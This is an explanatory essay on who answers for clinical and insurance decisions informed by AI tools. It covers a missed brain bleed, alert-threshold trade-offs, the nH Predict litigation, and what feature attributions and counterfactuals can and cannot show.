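# Accountability for AI-assisted decisions and the limits of model explanation

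## What it means to answer for a decision that an AI system informed

Accountability for AI-assisted decisions concerns who must explain and justify a decision that software contributed to, and who bears the consequences. The issue arises whenever a person signs off on something a model has scored, ranked or flagged, such as a loan, a work schedule or a diagnosis. Medicine is a good setting for studying it because doctors answered to patients, employers, professional tribunals and courts long before clinics used AI systems.

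Many researchers hope that explanation will keep such decisions accountable. Explainable AI develops methods for showing how a model arrived at its output, and in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) cite many papers that propose these methods as an answer to the accountability problem. They themselves see explainability as one tool for accountability that is not sufficient on its own. Judging that view requires a specific decision to examine and a clear idea of what answering for it involves.

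### Clinical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information, alerts or recommendations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates part of it, and the agency's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives dozens of examples. A drug-interaction checker compares a new prescription with the patient's other medicines and allergies and warns the prescriber of a conflict. An order set offers the tests and treatments that guidelines recommend for a type of patient, such as an adult with symptoms of pneumonia. Other programs analyse a patient's data for signs of stroke or sepsis and raise an alarm. Some analyse scans directly, for example to distinguish a stroke caused by a blocked vessel from one caused by bleeding. The FDA treats software that makes this distinction as a medical device.

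Some of these programs apply fixed rules and others use machine learning. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 17% of US physicians said that they use AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The clinician usually makes the final decision. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, a 2026 paper on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, reserves the label "autonomous" for systems whose output can lead to clinical action without mandatory human review. It defines the term this way because accountability usually falls on whoever makes the decision.

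### A missed brain bleed

A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms that may mean a stroke. A stroke can come from a clot that blocks a vessel in the brain or from a vessel that bleeds. The drug t-PA dissolves clots. *Medicolegal Considerations with Intravenous Tissue Plasminogen Activator in Stroke* summarises the trial that established it as a treatment. Patients who received t-PA within three hours were 32% more likely than patients on placebo to have little or no disability three months later, but 6.4% of them had a symptomatic brain hemorrhage within 36 hours, against 0.6% on placebo. Because t-PA makes an existing bleed worse, someone has to check a CT scan for blood before the patient receives it, and has to do so quickly.

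*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an experiment with mock jurors, uses a hypothetical case in which an AI system correctly flags a patient's scan as abnormal. The radiologist sees the flag, examines the images and concludes that there is no bleeding. Doctors give t-PA, and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage and sues the radiologist.

The story is realistic, though. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study at several hospitals, compared AI services with radiologists on brain CT scans. The radiologists missed 12 bleeds and the software missed 45, but each caught all the bleeds the other missed. The software also raised false alarms on 12.65% of the scans without a bleed, compared with 0.17% for the radiologists, or roughly 127 versus two per thousand. Anyone who works with such a tool has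 to dismiss many flags and will usually be right to do so. The override in the brain-bleed case therefore doesn't show carelessness by itself, and somebody has to ask the radiologist about it.

### Accountability as a relation

Much of the later literature uses a definition of accountability from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, where he thought "accountability" had become a word for good government in general. He proposed a narrower meaning, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can be a person or an organisation, and a forum can be a superior, a court, an auditor, a parliament or a professional body.

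Suppose a medical disciplinary tribunal takes up the patient's complaint in the brain-bleed case. The radiologist must first explain what happened and why, including which images they looked at and in what order, what the flag showed, and why it seemed wrong. The tribunal then questions that account. It might ask whether the radiologist read the scan in a hurry or went back to the region in question. Finally, it reaches a judgment and may clear the radiologist, issue a reprimand or restrict their right to practise.

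Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, since without it the actor is only supplying information. He chose the milder phrase "may face consequences" because some effective forums, such as ombudsmen, cannot punish anyone, and because forums also approve and reward. Consequences can include a ruined reputation or a veto.

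Answerability is the part of accountability that requires someone to give reasons. It carries no consequence by itself, and *An Interactionist View of Accountability* places it as the first step, before debate and sanction. A hospital that sends the patient an explanation and does nothing more has been answerable, but not fully accountable. People may also have to explain decisions they had no power to make. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of AI at work, found that clinicians kept both final authority and accountability, but in its finance cases the system had the authority and staff still had to explain the outcome to customers.

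Publishing information does not amount to accountability either. Transparency gives a forum material to examine, as Bovens grants, but it does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise it. The same limit applies to explainable AI. Even if a full account of a model's workings is public, the patient may still have nobody who is obliged to reply.

Bovens identified two complications in public administration that also arise in hospitals. One is the problem of many eyes, in which several forums examine the same conduct, each by its own criteria. A court will ask whether the radiologist met a legal standard, a tribunal whether the work was professional, and a hospital board whether the same thing could happen again. The other is the problem of many hands, in which outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to a result. A company trained the model, a hospital committee may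 have bought it and set the score above which it sends an alert, a radiologist read the scan, and another doctor ordered the drug. Bagave and colleagues point out that separate authorities govern these groups and that none oversees the whole chain. Even within one hospital, the duty to check the software is often shared. According to the federal health-technology office, ASTP (2025), three-quarters of US hospitals report that several entities are accountable for evaluating their predictive AI.

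A forum can get around the problem of many hands by holding the whole organisation to account, or its head, or any member it picks. Bovens finds it morally more adequate to judge each person by his or her actual contribution, and he names medical discipline as a field that works this way. To judge people this way, the forum must be able to find out what each of them contributed and, if software was involved, what the software contributed.

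### Cause, blame and compensation

The word "responsible" has several meanings that are easily confused with accountability. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) sorts them using a scheme adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility means only that something helped bring about the outcome. In the brain-bleed case, the drug and the radiologist's reading are both causes of the damage. The flag is not, because it was correct. If the software had missed the bleed and the radiologist had accepted its result, the software would also have been a cause, but that would not have made it accountable to anyone.

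Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* argues that an AI system can have tasks but not duties, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. The software therefore had the task of flagging bleeds, while the radiologist had a duty to the patient.

Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise. Many philosophers set two conditions for it, which *Artificial intelligence in health care* traces to Aristotle. The person must have had control over the decision, and must have understood well enough what the decision was and what was likely to follow. Someone who fails either condition is excused, unless the failure was itself reckless or negligent. The radiologist in the story clearly could have reported the bleed, so the first condition is met. It is disputed whether the second requires any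 understanding of how the model works.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. It can coincide with blame, but either can exist without the other. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that one can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution, as when an employer has to compensate someone for an employee's mistake. This seems to contradict *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, which makes causation a necessary condition of legal liability. The two are consistent if it is enough that the harm was caused by someone the liable party is responsible for.

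Accountability differs from all of these because it is a process that involves other people. A forum holds a hearing to establish whether there was any fault, so the process can begin before fault is found and can end in approval. Because accountability is a process of this kind, it cannot pass to the software. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that a clinician's accountability is not transferable to a system that lacks the capacity for ethical judgement. Bovens's definition supports the same conclusion on less contested grounds, since it requires no theory of machine consciousness. A program can print reasons for its output, but it has no obligation to a forum and no penalty would matter to it. A person or an organisation may bring those reasons to the hearing as evidence.

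*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where nobody has clearly been given the duties of choosing, validating, monitoring and correcting a clinical AI system, or nobody carries them out. Law may exist in such cases, but the forum cannot tell whom to call to account.

### What a patient, a board and a court would ask

The patient, the hospital's board and the court in the brain-bleed case would ask different questions. The patient wants to know what happened and who decided it. The board has to consider the risk to future patients. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) lists model bias, drifting accuracy and integration errors among the risks that call for structured oversight. The court has to decide whether the radiologist met the duty of care. Most of these questions fall into two groups.

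| Who asks | About the model's computation | About the system's part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | What in my scan made the software flag it? | Did software take part in reading my scan? Who overruled it, and did the doctor who ordered the drug know? |
| Hospital board | Does the model respond to blood, or to some quirk of our scanner? | Did the flag reach the radiologist in time? Who set the alert threshold, and does anyone review overrides? |
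| Court | Which region of the image produced the score? | Did the radiologist form a view before or after seeing the flag? Did hospital rules require a second reader when the two disagreed? |

Answering the questions in the middle column requires a computational explanation, an account of how a model turned its inputs into an output, which comes from examining the model. Answering those in the right-hand column requires visibility of the AI's role, meaning the ability to find out that an AI system took part in a decision, what it contributed, when, and who reviewed it. That information comes from time stamps, policies, contracts and the people who were there.

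A hospital can have an explanation of a model's output without a record of how staff used it, or the reverse. It might have a map of the pixels that drove the score but no way to tell whether the radiologist opened it. Or it might log when the flag appeared, when the radiologist viewed it and when the report went out, but use a commercial model it cannot inspect. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes a system that proposes clinical orders, and it addresses both needs. The system records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it gave each option, so that a reviewer can go through a missed diagnosis step by step. As a separate test of which findings the system actually relied on, the paper suggests removing results from the patient's chart and seeing what changes.

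Some questions fit neither column. "How often is this software wrong?" is about the model, but people can answer it by counting how often its results differ from confirmed diagnoses, without knowing how the model computes them. Only the radiologist can answer "Why did you disagree with the flag?"

In the brain-bleed case the right-hand column matters most, because the software was correct and the human reading failed. The middle column still matters, though. If the software had marked a patch of the image that looked like a harmless artefact, the radiologist's decision to overrule it would be much easier to justify, and the marking would be part of the defence. But the marking would help only if the radiologist had seen it at the time, which is also a fact about the system's part in the decision.

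When the software misses a bleed and the radiologist agrees with it, the developer has to account for the miss. This could have happened with any of the 45 bleeds that the AI services overlooked. An explanation of the computation may be the best way to find and correct the fault. The patient's lawyer will still start by asking whether the radiologist looked at the scan independently or assumed there was no bleed because the software had not flagged one.

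## How an AI output becomes a clinical decision, and who holds authority along the way

The radiologist in the brain-bleed case decided late in a long series of choices, and could see very little of what the company and the hospital had chosen before the flag appeared.

A ward alert shows the steps from AI output to clinical decision better than a scan reader does, because more people handle it. Some hospitals run software that repeatedly scores inpatients for the risk of deterioration, meaning a decline severe enough to require intensive care or kill the patient. When a score passes a set level, the software alerts someone. Suppose it sends an alert at two in the morning about a woman recovering from surgery on an ordinary ward.

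### From vendor to bedside

| Step | Who decides | What the next person can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The vendor's developers choose the past patients, the inputs and the outcome to predict | Accuracy figures and a product description, seldom the data |
| Purchase | Hospital executives, with IT staff and clinical leads | The product's name and a start date, seldom the contract |
| Local validation | Hospital analysts, if the hospital does any | A report to a committee |
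| Alert threshold | A committee, or the vendor if the hospital keeps the default | Alerts, but not the patients who scored just below the line |
| Notification | The same committee, or the IT staff who configure the record system | An alert on one screen, often with no sign of who else received it |
| Response | The nurse or doctor who gets the alert | A phone call or a note, if the recipient makes one |
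| Order | The doctor who signs | An order under the doctor's name |

Hospitals arrange this differently, and a careful one will show its staff more than the table allows.

Developers have to choose an outcome that past records contain, such as a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Transfers depend on how sick patients were, but also on how many beds were free and how readily doctors asked for one. The model's predictions therefore partly reflect the practices of the hospitals that supplied the data. The night nurse reads "high risk of deterioration", although the model predicts the risk of transfer.

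The purchase settles who does the work and who is responsible for it, and these can be different parties. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, distinguish an interface boundary, where users start tasks and software routes them, from an accountability boundary, where responsibility, evidence, review and sign-off sit. An outside company can take over the interface while the accountability boundary stays where it was. They theorize that this happens when an output is hard to check or when responsibility for it is hard to transfer. A deterioration alert seems to meet both conditions. Nobody can tell whether it is correct when it arrives, and prompt treatment may prevent the event that would have confirmed it. A nurse also cannot transfer a duty of care to a vendor.

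Hydari and Muzaffar offer propositions and illustrations rather than data, but people in the sector describe something similar. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, describes "a standoff" between health systems and the leading AI labs over who will control AI agents and take responsibility for them.

Local validation means running the model on the hospital's own patients, ideally before anyone acts on its output. Agyei examines the case of the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool built into a widely used record system. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital. At a threshold within the vendor's recommended range, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and still raised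 alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. A nurse would see the same alert whether or not the hospital had run such a test.

Then someone has to decide who gets the alert and when. A nurse can examine the patient at once but can't order most treatments, and the doctor who can order them may be three wards away. If both get the alert, each may assume that the other is dealing with it. Staff learn to close an alert that returns every hour, but if it is suppressed for eight hours after a dismissal, they may miss a real change in the patient's condition.

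Rules of this kind can also become hard to trace if a hospital gives the job to an AI agent and tells it in a plain-language prompt when to escalate. Hydari and Muzaffar point out that such a rule may have no owner, version history or test record, and they call the resulting backlog "rule debt". The hospital would still be accountable for the decisions, but it might be unable to say which rule had produced them.

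### What the threshold decides

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 inpatients will deteriorate. The committee has to choose the score at which the software sends an alert. Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients the software flags, and specificity is the share of the other patients it does not flag.

If the sensitivity is 80% and the specificity 90% at a lower threshold, the software flags 0.80 × 50 = 40 of the patients who will deteriorate, misses 10, and raises 0.10 × 950 = 95 false alerts. If a higher threshold reduces the sensitivity to 60% and increases the specificity to 98%, the software raises 30 true alerts, misses 20 patients, and raises 0.02 × 950 = 19 false alerts.

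| Per 1,000 inpatients | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 40 | 30 |
| False alerts | 95 | 19 |
| Missed patients | 10 | 20 |
| False discovery rate (share of alerts that are false) | 95 of 135, or 70% | 19 of 49, or 39% |
| False omission rate (share of unflagged patients who deteriorate) | 10 of 865, or 1.2% | 20 of 951, or 2.1% |

The lower threshold identifies 10 more patients but produces 76 more false alerts, or 7.6 for each extra patient. If missing a patient does harm *M* and a false alert does harm *F*, measured in the same unit, the lower threshold is better when 10*M* > 76*F*, or *M* > 7.6*F*. *M* and *F* have to be estimated separately, and both are hard to pin down. A false alert uses up a nurse's time, makes another patient wait, may lead to needless tests, and makes everyone less attentive to the next alert. The harm from a miss depends on whether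 an earlier warning would have led to treatment that helps. A committee that picks a threshold is making a judgment about these harms, even if it never discusses them.

The right alert threshold also depends on how often patients on a ward deteriorate. Where only 20 of 1,000 do, the same sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90% produce 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, so 86% of alerts are false. A threshold that suits a surgical ward may therefore be a bad one for a ward with healthier patients, even with the same model.

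Suppose the woman's score falls between the two thresholds. A nurse would get an alert at a hospital with the lower threshold but not at one with the higher threshold. An account of the model's computation would be identical at both, because the model did the same thing with the same inputs. It might show that her falling blood pressure contributed most to the score, but not that a committee at the second hospital had chosen to leave patients like her unflagged. A fuller account of the software would include the threshold, but not the committee's reasons for choosing it or the alternatives it rejected, which would be in the minutes if any were taken.

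Ward staff are also badly placed to notice when an alert threshold is too high. Although nurses can count false alerts, they get no alert for a patient the system misses, and that patient's later emergency may look like bad luck.

### Many hands

Suppose the woman dies at the hospital with the higher threshold. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He thought it difficult even in principle to say who is morally responsible for what many officials do together. Like Bovens after him, he preferred to judge each person individually. He argued that superiors often neither order nor foresee what their subordinates do, and that blaming the organisation as a whole lets its members avoid individual responsibility. He would ask whether each official helped to bring about the result, and whether ignorance or compulsion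 excuses them.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Teams build software from modules written by other teams and run it on machines made by other companies. One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Faulty code was only one of several causes. She described three other barriers to accountability: the acceptance of bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and software companies claiming ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

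Sometimes the problem of many hands is only that outsiders can't find out who was careless, and better records would help. The woman's death is harder, because a forum could know everything and still have trouble deciding who is to blame. The developers built a reasonable model and published its accuracy. The committee chose a defensible threshold and knew roughly how many patients the software would miss, 20 in every 1,000, though not which ones. The nurse received no alert and had no other reason to wake the doctor.

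Thompson's approach would naturally start with the committee, because it made its choice with this kind of outcome in mind. A forum might ask why the committee valued a missed patient at less than 7.6 false alerts. It might find the answer persuasive, for example if the ward had two nurses at night and could not have responded to 135 alerts. That would still be accountability in Bovens's sense, which allows a forum to approve.

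### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the decision power that rules or contracts assign. On a hospital ward, it belongs to the doctor who signs the order. Effective authority is the decision power that a person or system has in practice, given the available time and information, the defaults, and the penalties.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled how formal and real authority separate in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a boss has the right to overrule a subordinate but must spend effort to learn which option is best. A boss who has not learned this, and who thinks the subordinate wants roughly the same things, does best to approve whatever the subordinate proposes. If the boss becomes informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate in effect decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.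 Anything that lowers *E* shifts real authority to the subordinate, even though the boss keeps the formal right to overrule.

Software has no interests of its own, so the comparison is inexact, but the reasoning still applies. A doctor can form an independent view with ten minutes to examine the woman, but not with thirty seconds. A doctor that rushed will sensibly follow the alert if such alerts are usually right, or ignore it if they are usually wrong. Either way, the committee that set the threshold has made much of the decision.

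The interview study *From Tool to Agent* shows several ways authority can move. Three researchers interviewed 16 US workers: six physicians, five bankers and loan officers, and five people whose work involved scheduling, hiring or resource-allocation systems. Each interview took about 90 minutes at the person's workplace and included a demonstration of the system. The researchers sorted the transcripts under 102 codes, and a second coder checked a subset, with high agreement. They then compared who issued each decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences.

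In all six medical interviews, the AI was an assistant, advising a person who made the decision and answered for the result. One radiologist wanted the software to warn when its search for a bleed might be unreliable, for example because of the thickness or angle of the image slices. In banking, the AI was an arbiter, making the decision and leaving staff to explain it. A loan officer recalled two similar applicants, one approved and one refused, and could only apologize. Two branch managers knew of bankruptcies that followed medical events or natural disasters, but had little way to make the system consider those circumstances.

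The other five workers dealt with AI as a manager, whose output is the default. A recruiting director said that once there is a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". At a chain with automated scheduling, someone came by to check that the crew were following the system. The crew complied for a while, then drifted back to their own arrangements.

The result for medicine is weaker than it looks. Participants in each role came mainly from one industry, as the researchers acknowledge, so they can't separate the effect of role from that of industry. The six physicians' accounts of their own authority also don't show how much they had, since a doctor who defers to a tool without noticing would sincerely report making the final call.

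The researchers' distinction between an assistant and a manager is more useful here. An AI system is an assistant if evaluating and overruling its output is a normal part of the job. It is a manager if the organisation expects people to follow its output and justify any departure. A clinical alert can therefore change from an assistant to a manager without any change to the model.

Time pressure is what most directly reduces a nurse's power to disagree with an alert. If a proper response to an alert takes ten minutes, the lower threshold in the example creates 22.5 hours of work for every 1,000 patients, and the higher one creates about eight. With the same number of nurses, each alert gets less attention at the lower threshold, and a nurse who hasn't examined the patient has little basis for disagreeing with the alert. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice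 when other evidence shows it to be wrong, test what people do in that position.

Defaults are less conspicuous. Suppose the alert opens an order set with antibiotics and blood tests already ticked. Agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing takes several and perhaps a typed reason. The doctor can still untick every box, but the extra effort of disagreeing adds up over a night shift.

Mandatory use adds penalties for staff who ignore or dismiss alerts. A hospital may require staff to respond to every alert within 15 minutes or to justify each dismissal, and may count dismissals in their appraisals. These rules can be reasonable, since an alert that everyone ignores is of little use, and a written reason is useful evidence if the patient gets worse. But if staff have to give reasons only for dismissals, the alert meets the test for a manager, whatever the hospital's policy calls it. The hospital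 could correct some of the imbalance by reviewing a sample of the alerts that staff accepted, though this would take time.

### The moral crumple zone

If a person keeps formal authority over a decision but loses effective authority, they may take the blame for something they barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the system and the people who built it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which years of automation had given them little chance to practise. Much of the later discussion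 focused on the pilots' mistakes.

A nurse who dismisses four false alerts in a night, and then a fifth that turns out to be real, seems to fit the description. The chart shows the warning and that the nurse dismissed it. It probably doesn't mention the committee that accepted 95 false alerts to get 40 true ones.

The main objection is that the idea excuses too much. Clinicians train for years to weigh doubtful information, they can examine the patient, and patients rely on them to do so. If limited control were enough to make blame unfair, everyone who works with an imperfect tool would have an excuse and less reason to double-check. The brain-bleed case partly supports this objection, because the radiologist had the images, the skill and a correct warning. If a tribunal found the reading careless and reprimanded the radiologist, it would not be making the radiologist a crumple zone.

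That seems right about the radiologist, but it doesn't refute the concept. Elish's claim is about misplaced blame, and we can't tell whether blame is misplaced without knowing how much control the person had. The nurse's control depended on how many alerts came in that night, how much time there was for each, and what had happened to colleagues who ignored one. A forum can fault the nurse for not looking at the patient without lessening the committee's blame for setting such a low threshold for a ward with so few staff.

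According to Tanner, the American Medical Association argues that accountability should rest with whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm, and should not fall automatically on physicians alone. This position suits the physicians the association represents, but it is also close to what Thompson's approach would recommend.

### Guided or decided: the nH Predict litigation

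A federal court in Minnesota is hearing a dispute about who holds authority in practice. The case concerns insurance cover rather than treatment, but cover decisions often determine whether a patient stays in care. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages cover for post-acute care, such as a stay in a skilled nursing facility after a hospital admission. naviHealth's nH Predict tool compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate, among other things, how long the stay will last.

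The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who went into hospital with a fractured leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth admits that it did not cover the services he received after it denied coverage, but disputes much of the rest of the complaint.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), by Judge John Tunheim, summarises the plaintiffs' allegations. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians to decide coverage, regardless of what the patient's own doctor recommended. They say employees had to follow the tool's "rigid criteria" or risk dismissal. They also say UnitedHealth knew the tool was inaccurate, because appeals reverse more than 90% of claim denials, and that it issued new denials after patients won appeals. Even if the 90% figure were correct, it would not be the tool's error rate, because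 patients choose which denials to appeal, presumably the ones with better grounds. The parties also disagree about whether the tool produced the denials at all.

UnitedHealth Group replies that physicians make every denial. According to its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve coverage but may not deny it. The coordinators use nH Predict to plan for discharge and to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs the facility, though they choose the final date using their clinical judgement. If a coordinator can't establish that the care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians. Only they may refuse coverage, and the company says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient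 without relying on the tool.

In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company again denies the central allegations and adds that one of the appeal statistics appears to come from Medicare Advantage plans across the whole market.

Judge Tunheim wrote in 2025 that UnitedHealth "denies any use of nH Predict", citing a footnote in a 2024 brief, but the 2026 memorandum describes several uses. He may have shortened a denial that was limited to coverage decisions.

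In the main ruling so far, on 13 February 2025, Judge Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws behind them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealth told members in its policy documents that its clinical services staff and physicians make the decisions, and a court can, without interfering in Medicare's rules, check whether the company followed those documents. The remaining claims are therefore largely about who or what made the decisions.

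On 9 March 2026, in the same court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), magistrate judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of its AI Review Board's oversight of the tool, and of how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make post-acute recommendations. It may withhold the tool's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines, because the judge was not persuaded that they are relevant to the contract claims. She did not decide whether the tool makes coverage decisions, leaving that for a later stage.

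This is close to the distinction between the system's computation and its part in the decision, though the list of things to disclose includes "how nH Predict works". It also reflects the kind of claim that survived. If the plaintiffs were arguing that the tool was defective, UnitedHealth would probably find it much harder to withhold the code and data.

The latest rulings are procedural. In May 2026 the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the timetable for class certification, the step that decides whether the named plaintiffs may sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position. The *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September records that the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) shows that the amendment concerned a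 filed-rate defence, the argument that courts may not second-guess prices a company has filed with a regulator. When UnitedHealth Group filed the amended answer on 4 September, the court had neither certified a class nor decided whether the tool guided coverage decisions or determined them.

A 2024 Senate investigation, cited by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth started using both at the same time, it's impossible to tell from the increase alone how much was due to the tool and how much to naviHealth's staff, training and incentives.

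The company's account of formal authority could be true and the plaintiffs could still be right about effective authority. Suppose a review falls due on the date the tool predicts, the coordinator expects trouble for letting stays run past that date, and the medical director has only a few minutes to read the file. The director, a physician, then signs a denial that began with the tool's estimate, without having seen the estimate. The court has not addressed whether that would break a promise that physicians make the decisions. But if coordinators often move the dates and medical directors often extend stays past the prediction, the tool only guides them.

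Fairly ordinary records could distinguish these situations, including records of the gaps between predicted and actual discharge dates, the share of referred cases that medical directors approve, the time they spend on each case, and what happened to staff who departed from the estimate. The evaluation and disciplinary records that UnitedHealth must now produce are directly relevant to how staff were treated.

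## What an explanation of a model's computation contains

The discovery order in the nH Predict case covers documents on how the tool works. A company can describe that in many ways, each answering a different question. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 articles that study explanations with users in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*. They note that researchers sort explanations partly by the user's question, such as why the system gave this output, why it did not give another, or what it would do with different inputs. Researchers also distinguish local explanations, which concern one output, from global ones, which concern the whole model. A forum examining one patient's case mostly needs a local explanation.

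| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The model, one patient's values and a baseline for comparison | A number for each input | How much did each input add to the score? |
| Counterfactual | The model, one patient's values and limits on what may change | A similar case with a different output | What would have had to be different? |
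| Saliency map | The model and one image | A heat map laid over the image | Which parts of the image affected the output? |
| Written reasoning | A prompt to a language model | Text that accompanies the answer | What reasons does the text give for the answer? |
| Tracing of features and circuits | The model's internal activity on one input | Named components and the links between them | Through which internal steps did the input become the output? |

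### Dividing a risk score among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the model's output. A popular version, SHAP, comes from cooperative game theory, as the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP applies this rule by treating the inputs as the team and the model's output as the winnings.

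Let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when it has only the inputs in the set *S*. If the full set *N* contains *n* inputs, the contribution of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is how much input *i* changes the output when the model already has the inputs in *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The formula therefore averages the change from adding *i* over every order in which the model could receive the inputs.

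Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of deterioration from two inputs, her heart rate and her level of lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The baseline risk is 10%. Her lactate alone raises it to 30%, her heart rate alone to 20%, and both together to 60%.

| Order | Lactate adds | Heart rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Heart rate first | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
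| Average | 30 | 20 |

The contributions are 30 and 20 percentage points, which sum to the rise of 50.

A normal heart rate would lower the score by 30 points, from 60% to 30%, not by the 20 points a nurse might expect from these figures. Abnormal lactate alone adds 20 points, and an abnormal heart rate alone adds 10. The other 20 points appear only when both are abnormal, and the formula splits them equally between the two inputs. A different model, in which abnormal lactate alone gives a score of 40% and an abnormal heart rate alone gives 30%, has no joint effect but produces the same contributions of 30 and 20. The nurse can't tell from the attribution which of these models the hospital has. Because the attribution describes only the model, it also doesn't show whether slowing the patient's heart with a drug would make her any safer.

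Real models can have twenty inputs, which form more than a million sets, so programs often estimate the contributions from a sample of them. Someone also has to decide what it means for the model to lack an input. A common solution is to substitute values from other patients, so the contributions depend on whether those patients are healthy adults or people recovering from surgery.

Other attribution methods follow different rules and can explain the same output differently. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They checked, for example, whether two methods picked the same top inputs and agreed on whether each input raised or lowered the output. The methods often disagreed, and the data scientists surveyed for the paper often chose among them by rules of thumb.

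Changing the model can also change the ranking. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* reports that equally accurate classifiers for the same dataset may rank the inputs very differently. Each ranking may be correct, since the models may use different inputs. But a hospital that replaces one deterioration model with another could see a new set of "main risk factors" even if its patients haven't changed.

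Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). It applies to methods, including SHAP, whose contributions sum to the difference from the baseline and whose attribution for the sum of two models equals the sum of their attributions. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at some questions about the model's behaviour, such as whether a small increase in an input would raise the output. The result shows that SHAP can fail in this way, but it doesn't make every SHAP value useless. The paper recommends choosing a specific question and then querying the model directly. For example, the nurse who wants to know how a normal heart rate would change the score can enter one and see that the score would be 30%.

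### Finding a case with a different output

Counterfactual explanations automate this kind of query. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed them in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) as a way to explain a decision without describing the model's internals. A program searches for the smallest change to the inputs that would produce a different result. With an alert threshold of 50% in the example, the program could report that there would have been no alert if the patient's heart rate had been normal. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it with a normal heart rate.

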